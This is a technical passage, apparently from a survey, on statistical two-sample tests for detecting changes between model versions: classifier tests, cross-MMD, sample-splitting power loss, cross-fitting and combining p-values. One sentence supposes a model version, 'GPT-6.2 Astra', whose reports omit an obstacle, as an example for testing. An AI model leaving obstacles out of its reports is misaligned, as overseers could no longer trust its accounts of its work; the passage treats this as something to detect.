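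*Classification Logit Two-Sample Testing by Neural Networks* (2019) points out that a witness will detect the change once the test part is large enough, as long as its average is higher on the version where it was expected to be higher. If the direction learned in training is wrong, a larger test part makes rejection less likely.

The tester can do anything with the training part, including reading the answers, trying several kinds of distinguisher and keeping the best, but can use the test part only once. Retraining after a disappointing p-value and testing again on the same answers is double dipping. The two parts also have to be independent, and they may not be if answers to the same prompt end up in both.

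### Classifier two-sample tests

A classifier two-sample test uses the distinguisher's accuracy on the test part as its statistic. If the versions are identical, no distinguisher can do better than chance on new answers. With 100 test answers per version, guessing gets about 100 of the 200 right, and the distinguisher needs at least 113 for the test to reject at the 5% level. Even a distinguisher that is right only 60% of the time on each version's answers will reach this threshold in 86% of tests.

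Accuracy ignores how far each score is from the threshold, which reduces power. In the example with eight test answers, suppose the distinguisher assigns every answer with a score above 0.5 to the new version and gets seven of the eight right. Five of the 70 labellings give an accuracy at least that high, so the p-value is 0.071. This is no longer significant, whereas the difference in averages gave a p-value of 0.029 with the same answers and distinguisher.

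A rank test is a compromise that uses the order of the scores but not their size, so a few extreme scores can't dominate the result. The tester takes every pair of one old and one new answer and counts how often the new one scores higher, which in the example is 15 of 16 pairs. Only two labellings give a count of at least 15, so the p-value is again 0.029.

*Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* compared two kinds of test on four benchmark problems, using classifiers trained in the same way. Tests based on the classifier's accuracy had an average power of 55.3%, and tests based on its average score had 65.8%.

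### Cross-MMD

Cross-MMD applies the same two steps to maximum mean discrepancy, the kernel distance from the previous section. Let p and q be old and new answers in the test part, and p′ and q′ old and new answers in the training part. The statistic is

C = avg k(p, p′) + avg k(q, q′) − avg k(p, q′) − avg k(q, p′),

where each average runs over all pairs with one answer from each part. Ordinary MMD also compares answers within a part, and cross-MMD leaves those pairs out.

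The formula contains a witness function. For any answer a, let

w(a) = avg k(a, p′) − avg k(a, q′).

The function w(a) measures how much more similar an answer a is to the old training answers than to the new ones. C is the average of w over the old test answers minus its average over the new test answers. "Training" here only means storing some answers to compare others with.

Suppose the six reports from the earlier MMD example are split so that the training part holds "two tests failed" and "two tests passed" from the old version, and "all tests passed" and "all checks passed" from the new one. The test part then holds one report from each version. The old one, "one test failed", matches the old training reports in an average of 0.5 positions and the new training reports in none, so w = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The new one, "all tests ran", matches the old training reports in an average of 1 position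 and the new training reports in 1.5, so w = 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. C is therefore 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.

With more test answers, the tester can estimate how much C varies by chance:

σ̂² = (variance of w over the old test answers)/n_old + (variance of w over the new test answers)/n_new,

where n_old and n_new are the numbers of test answers. If the versions are the same, C/σ̂ has approximately a standard normal distribution, and the tester rejects at the 5% level when it exceeds 1.645.

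Ordinary MMD has no such simple threshold because it is a degenerate statistic. Its leading random term vanishes under the null hypothesis, and the distribution of the remaining term depends on the kernel and the unknown output distribution, so testers use permutations to set the threshold. In cross-MMD, once the training part is fixed, w turns each test answer into a single number, and C is the difference between two averages of independent numbers.

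*A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* proves that the normal approximation becomes exact as the samples grow, under conditions that the usual bounded kernels satisfy. In its simulations, the approximation held for data with 10 and 500 dimensions, and when one sample was ten times as large as the other. The distribution of ordinary MMD changed a lot between these cases.

In *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test*, Chatterjee and Ramdas (2025) get a normal distribution for the test statistic without setting aside part of the data. They order the data as pairs of one old and one new observation, and score each pair with a witness built from the pairs before it. Their test had about the same power as cross-MMD, and slightly less than ordinary MMD with permutations. One disadvantage is that it weights comparisons unevenly. The comparison between the first two pairs counts 100 times as much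 as the one between the 199th and the 200th.

### The factor of √2

Cross-MMD doesn't learn its kernel, so any difference in power between it and a full-sample test with the same kernel is due to the split. Kim and Ramdas (2020), in *Dimension-agnostic inference using cross U-statistics*, calculated this difference for a simpler problem: testing whether the mean μ of n independent vectors with covariance matrix Σ is zero.

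To run a paired comparison of two model versions, a tester can measure d features of both answers to each prompt, such as length and number of hedging words, and subtract one version's measurements from the other's. This gives a vector X with d entries for each prompt. If the versions are the same, X has mean zero.

The full-sample statistic averages the inner product XᵢᵀXⱼ over all pairs of different prompts, where Xᵢ is the vector for prompt i. The split statistic averages it only over pairs with one prompt from each part. Let κ be the share of prompts in one part. We derive the power of the split test in five steps.

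1. Each product has expected value μᵀμ, the sum of the squared entries of μ, so both statistics estimate μᵀμ.
2. When μ is zero, each product has variance tr(Σ²), the sum of the squared entries of Σ, and the products of different pairs are uncorrelated. An average over r pairs therefore has variance tr(Σ²)/r.
3. The full-sample test has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and the split test has κ(1 − κ)n². With 200 prompts, that is 19,900 pairs against at most 10,000.
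4. Dividing μᵀμ by the standard deviation of the split statistic gives its signal term, n√(κ(1 − κ)) μᵀμ / √tr(Σ²).
5. In large samples, the statistic is approximately normal and a small μ barely changes its variance, so

power ≈ Φ(z_α + n√(κ(1 − κ)) μᵀμ / √tr(Σ²)).

The product κ(1 − κ) is largest when κ is 1/2, so splitting the sample in half is best. The signal term is then nμᵀμ / (2√tr(Σ²)). The full-sample test's signal term is nμᵀμ / √(2 tr(Σ²)), which is larger by a factor of √2. The split test uses about half as many pairs, so its variance is twice as large and its standard deviation is √2 times as large.

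At the 5% level, a full-sample test with 80% power has a signal term of 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487. Testing on half the data divides this term by √2, giving 1.758, and reduces the power to Φ(1.758 − 1.645), or about 55%. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Power of the full-sample test | Split into equal parts | Split 80 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 24% |
| 80% | 55% | 41% |
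| 90% | 66% | 50% |
| 99% | 88% | 73% |

The power formula assumes normally distributed data, a number of features that grows in proportion to n, and variances that are neither close to zero nor very large in any direction. It also assumes that the split share stays constant and that the difference between the versions is small, with μᵀμ at most of order √d/n. Kim and Ramdas need much weaker conditions for the p-value, which is valid in large samples for any number of features. In the paired design, the tester can also get an exact p-value by swapping version labels within prompts, as in the earlier paired test.

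The factor also appears to hold for two-sample tests, although the evidence there comes from simulations. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* used the formula in reverse to predict the power of ordinary MMD from that of cross-MMD, and the predictions closely matched the power of the permutation test on normally distributed data.

A test based on accuracy loses more power. Kim and Ramdas cite an earlier result on linear classifiers in which the corresponding factor, compared with a classical full-sample test, is √π, or about 1.77. If the classical test has 80% power, the accuracy test has about 40%. Part of this loss comes from splitting the sample, and part from reducing each score to right or wrong.

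Kim and Ramdas tried to eliminate the factor of √2 and failed. They leave open whether it is unavoidable for a test whose threshold doesn't depend on the number of features.

### How much more data makes up the loss

The signal term in Kim and Ramdas's test is proportional to the number of prompts, so the tester needs √2 times as many prompts, or 41% more, to make up for the factor of √2 lost to splitting. The extra prompts in one part of the sample improve the estimate of the direction in which the versions differ, and those in the other part let the tester measure the difference along that direction more precisely.

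The calculation changes if the direction is already known. Suppose there are 100 uncorrelated features with standard deviation 1, and the update raises each by 0.042. A test of one feature on 200 prompts would detect this shift only about 15% of the time. A tester who doesn't know which features have changed needs about 200 prompts for 80% power with the full-sample quadratic test, and about 283 with the split test.

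A tester who expects all 100 features to rise equally can add them up. The sum rises by 4.2 and has a standard deviation of 10, so about 35 prompts are enough for 80% power. If this tester still sets aside half of the 35 for training, power again falls to 55%. Restoring 80% power now takes about 70 prompts, because the signal term of a linear score grows only with the square root of n and the training half adds nothing when the weights are already fixed.

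A tester who suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra's reports omit an obstacle should have a grader mark whether each report mentions it, then run the test on all the reports without splitting them. Splitting makes sense for changes that the tester can't describe in advance.

### When a trained statistic is worth the split

A trained statistic has to separate the versions well enough to make up for the smaller test sample. Suppose a tester has 200 answers per version and a fixed score whose average differs by 0.2 standard deviations between versions. Testing on all the answers gives 64% power. The tester could instead train a distinguisher on half the answers and test on the other half. Power is then 68% if the distinguisher's average score differs by 0.3 standard deviations on new answers, but only 55% if it differs by 0.25. Training increases power only if this difference exceeds √2 × 0.2, or about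 0.28, and the tester doesn't know either difference in advance.

Training the kernel can help a lot when a simple kernel suits the data badly. In one artificial problem in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, two distributions have nine clusters in the same places. The distributions differ only in the shapes of the clusters, and this difference varies from cluster to cluster. A Gaussian kernel measures similarity the same way everywhere, because it depends only on the distance between two points, while a kernel built from a neural network can adapt to each cluster.

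The same paper compared real handwritten digits with digits generated by a neural network. With 400 images in each sample, the deep kernel detected the difference 99.6% of the time, and a Gaussian kernel with a tuned width did so 36.3% of the time. Choosing the Gaussian kernel's width also required a training part, so these figures don't compare splitting with not splitting. But even with 800 images in each sample, the Gaussian kernel detected the difference only 79.7% of the time. A full-sample Gaussian test would therefore probably have detected the difference less often than the deep kernel.

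The same reasoning favours the simple Gaussian kernel on measurements from simulated particle collisions. With 5,000 observations, the deep kernel had 69.9% power and the Gaussian kernel had 65.9%. With 10,000, the Gaussian kernel detected the difference every time, so a tester who already knew a good width and could use all the data would have done better without the neural network. With 1,000 observations, the Gaussian kernel was slightly ahead even after the split, at 13.2% against 11.3%.

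*Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* directly compares splitting the data with using all of it to both choose the kernel and run the test, though only for a short list of simple kernels. On three kinds of data, with 5,000 simulated trials for each setting, learning the kernel weights from all the data gave at least as much power as every split the researchers tried. When the tester had to pick one kernel instead of a weighted combination, using 10% of the data to choose it and the rest to test was sometimes better than using all the data for both.

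The correction for using the same data twice requires estimates that are jointly normal, so the researchers used a fast version of MMD that compares each observation with only a few others. This version has much more random variation than ordinary MMD. They could not extend the method to ordinary MMD or to neural networks, so their results provide little evidence about a distinguisher trained on text. In one case they include, two distributions differed only in a way that the fourth kernel on a list could detect. With the first three kernels, every valid test rejected just 5% of the time. Adding the fourth raised the power of all the tests, and adding an uninformative fifth lowered it again.

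### How much to learn in advance

An equal split is best for Kim and Ramdas's statistic, but the best ratio depends on how much there is to learn. In the experiments with simple kernels, a list of one kernel left nothing to learn, so every training observation was wasted and power fell steadily as the training share grew. With six kernels to weight, power was poor at training shares of both 10% and 80%. For deep kernels, a theoretical bound favours training on a number of observations roughly proportional to N^(3/4), where N is the total, so with 16 times as much data the training part would be about eight times as large.

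Researchers also disagree about what to learn from the training part. A deep-kernel test learns how to measure similarity, then builds a new witness from the test answers. Kübler and colleagues learn the whole witness in advance. They argue that a kernel keeps many features that have little to do with the difference, and these add noise to the test. A fully trained witness is more likely to overfit the training data, so they use regularisation (a penalty on complicated functions) and cross-validation to counter this. Their tests did better than the deep-kernel tests on several of the same benchmarks, including the particle data.

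Fixed statistics, which need no training, have improved too. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* introduces a test that blends each old observation with each new one twice, once mostly old and once mostly new, and adds random noise. If the old and new observations come from the same distribution, the two sets of blends also share a distribution, so a permutation test checks whether the two sets differ. In the paper's experiments, this test, which doesn't split the sample, matched or outperformed leading kernel tests. A tester would first have to convert texts into numerical vectors to use it.

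Splitting is hardest to justify when there are few answers. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* warns that a kernel trained on too little data will overfit, and the split then leaves the tester with a poor statistic and a small test sample. The tester can instead train the distinguisher on other data, such as answers collected during an earlier update. The distinguisher is then fixed before the new comparison begins, so every new answer can go into the test. This helps only if the new update changes the answers in some of the same ways as the old one.

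## Cross-fitting, in which every output serves both training and testing

After a single split, each answer either trains the distinguisher or tests it. Cross-fitting uses every answer for both. The tester divides the data into K parts, called folds, and trains K distinguishers, each on all the folds but one. Each distinguisher then scores only the fold left out of its training data, and the tester averages the K results.

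With five folds, each distinguisher trains on 80% of the answers, and every answer is used once for testing. Chen and Lei believe their test is the first to use cross-fitting in classifier-based two-sample testing. The method could recover much of the power lost by splitting the data, but the five rounds of training and testing reuse the same answers, which causes the most problems when the two versions are identical.

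### The K-fold rank-sum test

Chen and Lei compare real labels with labels drawn from a classifier's probabilities. Their data are triples (X, Y, Y′) of an input, its real label and its drawn label. When comparing two model versions, X is a prompt, Y is the old version's answer and Y′ is the new version's. In both problems, Y and Y′ are independent once X is known, and the null hypothesis is that they have the same distribution given X.

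1. Have both versions answer n prompts, and divide the prompts at random into K equal folds. Both answers to a prompt go into the same fold.
2. For each fold k, train a distinguisher g₋ₖ on the other folds. It takes a prompt with an answer and gives a score between 0 and 1, higher for answers that look like the new version's.
3. Score the answers in fold k and compute the rank statistic from the previous section, the share of old-new pairs in which the new answer scores higher:

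Tₖ = (1/nₖ²) Σ 1{g₋ₖ(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) < g₋ₖ(Xⱼ, Y′ⱼ)}.

The sum runs over all i and j in the fold, which contains nₖ prompts, and 1{…} is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Ties are broken at random.

4. Average the K results to get T.
5. Estimate the variance. For each prompt i in a fold, let aᵢ be the share of the fold's new answers that score above the old answer to prompt i. Let bᵢ be the share of the fold's old answers that score below the new answer to prompt i. Compute the sample variance of aᵢ + bᵢ within each fold, and average these variances over the folds to get σ̂².
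6. Reject at the 5% level if √n(T − ½)/σ̂ is above 1.645.

Tₖ estimates the distinguisher's AUC, the probability that it scores a random new answer above a random old one. If the versions are identical, the AUC is ½ for every distinguisher. (A tester who allows a tolerance δ replaces ½ with ½ + δ in the last step.)

Suppose 1,000 prompts in five folds give AUCs of 0.54, 0.55, 0.52, 0.56 and 0.53. Their average, T, is 0.54. If σ̂ is 0.408, the standard error σ̂/√n is 0.0129, so T is 3.1 standard errors above ½ and the p-value is 0.001.

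Chen and Lei prove that the test is valid in large samples for a finite set of labels, under conditions explained below. Their proof does not cover free text, but it may well extend to it, because its main steps concern the distinguisher's scores, which are numbers whatever the labels are. A text distinguisher would still have to meet the same conditions, which are harder to check for a large neural network than for logistic regression.

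Because both versions answer the same prompts, the prompts alone contain no information about which version wrote an answer, so the distinguisher has to learn how answers relate to prompts. In simulations with two labels, Chen and Lei trained a separate logistic regression for each label, so that the same input could count as evidence for one sample under one label and for the other sample under the other label. Samples that share inputs are dependent, whereas textbook guarantees for classifiers usually assume independent samples. For a linear distinguisher in which only s of p features matter, Chen and Lei show that LASSO regression, which sets most coefficients to zero, still estimates the true coefficients with an error of order √(s log(p)/n).

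### The gain with 1,000 answers per version

If the versions are identical and the answers are independent, an AUC computed from n answers per version has a standard error of

√((2n + 1)/(12n²)) ≈ 1/√(6n).

A test at the 5% level has 80% power when the distinguisher's true AUC is 2.487 standard errors above ½, the same multiple as in the previous section. The following comparison uses this multiple with 1,000 answers per version.

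| | One even split | Five folds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per version that train each distinguisher | 500 | 800 |
| Answers per version that the test scores | 500 | 1,000 |
| Standard error of the AUC | 0.0183 | 0.0129 |
| AUC detectable with 80% power | 0.545 | 0.532 |

The five-fold test compares answers only within a fold, so it uses 200,000 pairs instead of the million that 1,000 answers per version allow. This barely matters, because each answer is still compared with 200 from the other version, and the standard error is 0.0129 either way. The figures in the last column assume that T has a normal distribution with this standard error, as it would if the five results were independent.

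The calculation also ignores the pairing of answers by prompt, and this pairing can make the test more precise. Let u and u′ be the relative ranks, from 0 to 1, of the old and new answers to one prompt. If the versions are identical, aᵢ + bᵢ is approximately 1 − u + u′. Each rank has variance 1/12, so the variance of the sum is (1 − r)/6, where r is the correlation between u and u′. If r = 0, the variance is 1/6 and σ̂ is about 0.408, as in the example above. The ranks are positively correlated if, for instance, the distinguisher gives high scores to both answers whenever the prompt is about medicine. With r = 0.5, the standard error falls to 0.0091 and the detectable AUC to 0.523.

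Cross-fitting also tends to improve the distinguisher, because it trains on 800 prompts instead of 500. The best possible distinguisher ranks answers by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an answer under the new version divided by its probability under the old one. Chen and Lei show that a trained distinguisher's AUC falls short of the best by at most twice its average error in estimating that ratio.

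### Dependence between folds

Each prompt's answers test one distinguisher and help train the other four. With 1,000 prompts, any two of the five distinguishers share 600 of their 800 training prompts. These overlaps make the five AUCs dependent, so the standard error for an average of independent results does not automatically apply.

The dependence would be harmless if training always produced the same distinguisher. The test would then apply one fixed score to all 1,000 prompts, and an ordinary central limit theorem would give a normal distribution. Chen and Lei require a weaker condition called stability, which means that replacing one training prompt and its answers barely changes the distinguisher. Methods that average over the data are usually stable, because each of n prompts contributes only about 1/n to the result.

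By the Efron–Stein inequality, the variance that the training data add to any quantity is at most half the sum, over all training prompts, of the average squared change from replacing that prompt. Suppose that replacing any one of 800 prompts moves the relative rank of a new answer by 0.001. The training data then add a variance of at most ½ × 800 × 0.001² = 0.0004, far below 0.083, the variance of a relative rank across answers. If each replacement moves the rank by 0.03, the bound is 0.36, which is too large to be useful. With n training prompts, the bound is small only if the changes are typically much smaller than 1/√n.

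The cross-validation central limit theorem, which Chen and Lei take from earlier work by Lei, turns this into a statement about the average over folds. Let ℓ(Z, D) be the contribution of a test item Z when the distinguisher was trained on data D. Average ℓ(Z, D) over all the training sets that could have occurred, and let σ² be the variance of this average from one test item to another. If replacing one training item typically changes ℓ by much less than σ/√n, then

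√n × (average contribution − its expected value given the trained distinguishers)/σ

has approximately a standard normal distribution in large samples. The folds then behave as if they were independent.

In the rank-sum test, ℓ is aᵢ + bᵢ, with the shares in the fold replaced by the corresponding probabilities. To apply the theorem, Chen and Lei assume three things about the distinguisher:

- Its scores do not crowd together, in the sense that their probability density stays below a fixed bound. Otherwise a tiny change in the scores could reorder many answers.
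- Replacing one training triple changes the score of a new answer by much less than 1/√n, and large changes are very rare.
- The variance σ² stays above a fixed positive number, however large the sample.

As with a single split, the distinguisher does not have to be accurate for the test to be valid.

### Identical versions

The false-alarm rate depends on how the test behaves when the two versions are the same. In that case, the assumption about σ² fails for many distinguishers because of a symmetry in the training data.

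1. If the versions are identical, exchanging the old and new answers to every training prompt produces a training set that was equally likely to occur.
2. Logistic regression, like most classifiers, treats its two labels alike. After the exchange it learns the opposite ranking, so an answer that was near the top is now near the bottom.
3. Averaged over all possible training sets, every answer therefore has a relative rank of ½.
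4. The averaged contribution ℓ is then the same for every test item, and σ² is exactly zero.

Chen and Lei defend their assumption with a calculation for one fixed training set. For a given distinguisher, the variance of aᵢ + bᵢ is positive, about (1 − r)/6. But the theorem uses the variance that remains after averaging over training sets. If the versions clearly differ, nearly every training set leads to much the same ranking, so the two variances are close. If the versions are identical, the ranking is noise, and any ranking is as likely as its reverse, so they cancel in the average.

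The assumptions about density and stability cannot both hold in this case either, unless r is close to 1. When a distinguisher with a fixed number of features is trained on n prompts, its scores differ from 0.5 only by amounts of order 1/√n, so they get closer together as n grows. Replacing one prompt changes the scores by amounts of order 1/n. Relative to the spread of the scores, this change is of order 1/√n, which is too large for the theorem.

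The same gap appears in an earlier theorem by Chen and Lei (2024), who use cross-fitting in *De-biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing* to compare two samples with the help of quantities estimated from the data. They assume that the fitted functions converge to a fixed function as the samples grow, and that the comparison based on this function is not degenerate. A distinguisher trained on two different versions can approach such a limit, which is the best way of telling the versions apart, but when the versions are identical there is no best way and the learned ranking does not converge.

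The argument does not apply to one type of distinguisher, LASSO regression with a strong enough penalty. When it finds no clear difference, it sets every coefficient to zero. All answers then get the same score, so random draws settle every comparison. These draws are independent across folds, so the variance is positive and the false-alarm rate is correct.

A simple example shows that the test itself can fail, which the failed assumption alone doesn't prove. Suppose the distinguisher looks only at the length of an answer and learns only whether longer answers suggest the new version or the old one. In each of five folds, let z be the standardised difference in length between new and old answers. If the versions are identical, the five values of z are independent and have a standard normal distribution. Say they are 1.2, 0.5, −0.3, 1.4 and 1.1.

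For each fold, the other four values have a positive sum, so every distinguisher learns that longer answers suggest the new version. The test statistic is (1.2 + 0.5 − 0.3 + 1.4 + 1.1)/√5 = 1.74. The p-value is 0.041, and the test reports a change. If all five values had the opposite sign, every distinguisher would learn the opposite rule, and the statistic would still be 1.74.

Unless the total is close to zero, the cross-fitted statistic is the absolute value of the full-sample one. The test compares it with a threshold meant for a statistic that is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the false-alarm rate is 10% instead of 5%. A two-sided test of length on the full sample would have given the correct p-value of 0.081. A single split avoids this problem because the half that determines the direction is not used in the test.

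### Swapping two halves

Kim and Ramdas reach a similar conclusion for two folds. They again test whether the average vector of feature differences between the versions is zero. Let μ̂₁ and μ̂₂ be the average vectors in two halves with m prompts each. The split statistic projects the first half onto the direction μ̂₂ learned from the second:

S₁ = √m μ̂₁ᵀμ̂₂ / s₁,

where s₁ is the standard deviation of the projected values. Swapping the halves gives S₂ = √m μ̂₁ᵀμ̂₂ / s₂. Each statistic has a standard normal distribution in large samples. Kim and Ramdas prove that their sum need not have a normal distribution, even though both parts do.

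The case of one feature shows why. Let z₁ and z₂ be the standardised averages in the two halves. If they have the same sign, S₁ + S₂ is |z₁| + |z₂|. If they have opposite signs, it is −(|z₁| + |z₂|). The sum can be near zero only if both averages are, so its distribution has two peaks, one on each side of zero. A tester who treats S₁ and S₂ as independent divides their sum by √2 and rejects if the result is above 1.645. The false-alarm rate is then ½ × (1 − 0.9²) = 9.5%.

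With many features of similar variance, the dip disappears but the false-alarm rate gets worse. The standard deviations s₁ and s₂ are then almost equal, so S₁ and S₂ are almost the same number. Averaging them adds no information, but the tester calculates the standard error as if it did. The standard error is therefore too small by a factor of √2, and a test at the 5% level gives false alarms about 12% of the time.

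The same factor appears with five folds. If a linear distinguisher weights each feature by its average difference in the training data, its test results are sums of products between training prompts and test prompts. Any two prompts from different folds are paired twice, once with each of them in the test fold, and give nearly the same product both times. Adding a number to itself quadruples its variance, whereas adding two independent numbers with equal variance doubles it. The variance is therefore twice as large as the test assumes, whatever the number of folds.

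Correcting the standard error for this raises the smallest AUC that the five-fold test can detect from 0.532 back to 0.545, the same as for a single split. The remaining advantage is that the distinguishers train on more data and so have a higher AUC. In Kim and Ramdas's problem, using the earlier example with 200 prompts, five folds use 16,000 products, compared with 10,000 for an even split and 19,900 for the full sample. When the split test has 55% power, a correctly calibrated five-fold test has about 72%. Swapping two halves adds almost no power, because it uses the same 10,000 products again.

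Swapping also brought little benefit in an experiment on a related problem. In *T-Cal*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023) test whether a classifier's predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. One of their tests compares two samples taken from different halves of the data. They swapped the halves, averaged the two statistics, and used 1,000 simulations from the known distribution to set the 5% threshold. Because this threshold was set for the averaged statistic, extra false alarms could not be mistaken for extra power. The swap did not significantly improve the power, and both versions were less powerful than their main test, which does not split the data. However, they do not use either half to train a distinguisher, so the result supports the argument about double counting only indirectly.

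### Chen and Lei's simulations

The main evidence for the five-fold test comes from Chen and Lei's own simulations. They generated inputs with 200 features and yes-or-no labels from a logistic model. To measure false alarms, they gave the classifier the true probabilities, so the two samples had the same distribution. They then ran 500 tests at the 5% level for each sample size.

| Number of inputs | Five folds | One even split |
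|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| 2,000 | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| 3,000 | 3.6% | 4.4% |

Chen and Lei conclude from these rates that their stability assumption seems to hold. But the rates are hard to reconcile with the calculation for linear distinguishers. A false-alarm rate of 12% would produce about 60 rejections in 500 tests, but the five-fold test rejected 24, 26 and 18 times, a gap too large to be due to chance. The calculation used a simpler distinguisher than logistic regression, but logistic regression also learns a linear score for each label, and nothing obvious about it would remove the double counting, so the discrepancy remains unexplained. The simulations do show that the false-alarm rate can be close to 5% even when the assumption about σ² fails.

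Chen and Lei also compared power on the same kind of data, with 50 tests per setting. The five-fold test rejected more often than the single split at every sample size. But the samples differed greatly because Chen and Lei had reversed the sign of all the classifier's coefficients, and the best possible distinguisher had an AUC of about 0.95. They measured the largest tolerance that each test could still show was exceeded. With so large a difference, every training set leads to a similar ranking and the central limit theorem is reliable. The result supports cross-fitting for precisely measuring changes that are easy to see. It provides less support for using cross-fitting to search for subtle changes, where the distinguisher has learned little beyond noise.

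In another experiment, only five of the 200 features affected the labels. With 1,000 inputs, a LASSO distinguisher gave the five-fold test much more power than ordinary logistic regression or XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. A tester who expects an update to affect only a few measurable features can therefore gain power by using a distinguisher that selects a few features. LASSO may also protect against false alarms, since it can return a constant score when nothing has changed.

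### Restoring a normal limit with added noise

*MATCH* (Cai, Guo and Hu, 2026) avoids the degeneracy by adding noise. It deals with regression models for outcomes that are not ordinary numbers, such as income distributions or points on a sphere. It tests whether a flexible model predicts better than a restricted one, for instance one that ignores a certain variable. The obvious test compares the two models' squared errors on held-out data.

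If the restricted model is correct, the ideal versions of both models make identical predictions, so the difference between their errors is zero for every observation. With fitted models, the difference consists only of estimation error, whose distribution is hard to work out. A distinguisher has the same problem when the versions being compared are identical, because even the ideal distinguisher then does no better than chance.

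Cai and colleagues multiply every error by a random number with mean 1 and variance ½, drawn separately for each model and observation. This leaves the expected difference unchanged but adds noise that does not vanish when the models agree. The statistic is normal in large samples if the squared estimation errors of both models shrink faster than 1/√n. The random numbers are independent across observations, so the main source of noise is also independent across folds.

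The researchers can therefore prove that cross-fitting increases power against alternatives for which the flexible model's advantage shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If a single split trains on a share ρ of the data, its signal is √(1 − ρ) times that of the cross-fitted test. Compared with an even split, cross-fitting multiplies the signal by √2, which would raise a test's power from 50% to 75%. In simulations with 200 and 400 observations, the cross-fitted test was generally more powerful. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.0% to 7.4% across nine kinds of problem, compared with 2.4% to 5.8% for the single split.

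The added noise makes small differences harder to detect, however. The flexible model's advantage is roughly the squared distance between the two models' predictions, so when the distance halves, the advantage falls to a quarter, and detecting it takes 16 times as much data. A test whose signal is proportional to the distance itself needs only four times as much.

As a rough calculation, suppose a tester with 1,000 answers per version compares a distinguisher's squared error with that of a coin flip, which is always 0.25. The random multipliers give the average difference a standard error of 0.25/√2,000, or 0.0056. For 80% power, the distinguisher would have to reduce the squared error by 0.014. If its scores are normally distributed, this corresponds to an AUC of about 0.63, even with perfect training. The rank-sum test, corrected for the double counting, can detect an AUC of about 0.545.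 So the MATCH approach makes the normal approximation reliable, but it would miss many changes that a single split can find.

### Checking the false-alarm rate directly

A developer that still has the old version can measure the false-alarm rate of the complete five-fold test, including the training, instead of relying on a theorem. To do this, the developer repeatedly draws both samples from the old version, as described earlier, and runs the test on them. In 400 repetitions, a true rate of 5% would give about 20 rejections and 12% would give about 48, a large enough difference to tell the two rates apart. If the rate is too high, the developer can replace the threshold of 1.645 with the 95th percentile of the simulated statistics.

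These 400 repetitions require training 2,000 distinguishers and, with 1,000 prompts, generating 800,000 answers from the old version. Training a logistic regression on a few dozen features takes little time, so most of the work is generating the answers. Shuffling the version labels within each prompt, as in the earlier paired test, avoids the extra answers but not the retraining.

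## Repeated random splits and combined p-values

The result of a split test depends on the random seed as well as on the answers. Two analysts can test the same answers with the same kind of distinguisher, and one can get p = 0.03 while the other gets p = 0.20 because their seeds split the answers differently. Meinshausen and colleagues called this a "p-value lottery" in *P-Values for High-Dimensional Regression* (2008). Cross-fitting doesn't remove the problem, because its folds are also random.

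Running the test on many random splits and combining the p-values makes the result less dependent on the seed, and can recover some of the power lost to splitting. However, the p-values aren't independent, because they all come from the same answers, and the threshold for the combined p-value has to allow for that.

### How often two analysts disagree

Guo and Shah (2024) use a simple model of the lottery in *Rank-transformed subsampling*. Each split gives a normally distributed test statistic with standard deviation 1 and mean μ, which is 0 if the versions are identical and positive if they differ. The statistics from any two splits of the same data have correlation ρ.

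Kim and Ramdas's split statistic has a ρ of about 0.5 when there are many features of similar variance, because two random splits have about half of their pairs of prompts in common.

In the earlier case, where a split test has 55% power, two analysts using different seeds reach opposite conclusions 33% of the time if ρ is 0.5. They consistently agree only if the change is so small that both miss it or so large that both detect it.

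A dishonest analyst can also exploit the p-value's dependence on the random split. In the same model, an analyst who tries 20 seeds on identical versions and reports the smallest p-value gets one below 0.05 in 34% of cases.

Cross-validation has the same weakness. Ritzwoller and Romano (2024) show this in *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics* with data from an election experiment in Sierra Leone. They used ten-fold cross-validation to choose which of 48 characteristics of 390 candidates to keep in a regression. The number kept depended on the random folds. The two most common outcomes were to keep 14 characteristics and to keep none, and each occurred more than 20% of the time.

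### Why Fisher's method fails

Suppose a tester runs five splits and gets p-values of 0.04, 0.02, 0.012, 0.30 and 0.028, in that order. Four of the five are below 0.05.

Each split applies the same random procedure to the same answers, so the order of the splits doesn't matter and the p-values are exchangeable. They are not independent, because if the new version's answers happen to be longer in this sample, the tests on most splits will detect the difference.

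The classical way to combine p-values is Fisher's method, which computes −2 times the sum of their logarithms and compares it with a chi-squared distribution. *Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2018) points out that Fisher assumed the p-values were independent. For the five p-values above, the method gives 0.0003 because it treats them as if they came from five separate experiments.

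In the extreme case, every split of a dataset gives the same p-value. The splits then provide only one piece of evidence, so the correct combined p-value is that shared value. Fisher's method at the 5% level instead rejects whenever the shared p-value is below 0.16 with five splits, or below 0.25 with 20. Its false-alarm rate is therefore 16% or 25%, and it increases with the number of splits.

### Rules that allow any dependence

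The Bonferroni rule multiplies the smallest of K p-values by K, which gives 5 × 0.012 = 0.06 here. It is valid regardless of how the p-values depend on each other, because the chance that at least one of five falls below 0.01 is at most five times 0.01. But with 100 splits, rejecting at the 0.05 level requires a p-value of 0.0005 or less, which is unlikely if all the splits give about 0.02.

The mean of several p-values is not a valid p-value. Suppose that the versions are identical and the test is run on two random splits. In 10% of datasets, the first p-value, x, is uniform between 0 and 0.10, and the second is 0.10 − x. In the other 90%, both are uniform between 0.10 and 1. Each p-value is valid on its own, and the two are exchangeable, but their mean is exactly 0.05 in 10% of datasets. Rejecting when the mean is at most 0.05 therefore gives a false-alarm rate of 10%.

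Doubling the mean fixes this for any kind of dependence, and Vovk and Wang note that no smaller factor works in general. Twice the mean of the five p-values is 0.16, mostly because of the single 0.30.

Twice the median is less sensitive to one unlucky split. Its proof is short:

1. If the versions are identical, each split gives a p-value of at most α/2 with probability at most α/2.
2. The expected share of splits with such a p-value is therefore also at most α/2. Dependence doesn't matter, because expected values add up regardless.
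3. By Markov's inequality, a share with an expected value of α/2 reaches one half with probability at most α.
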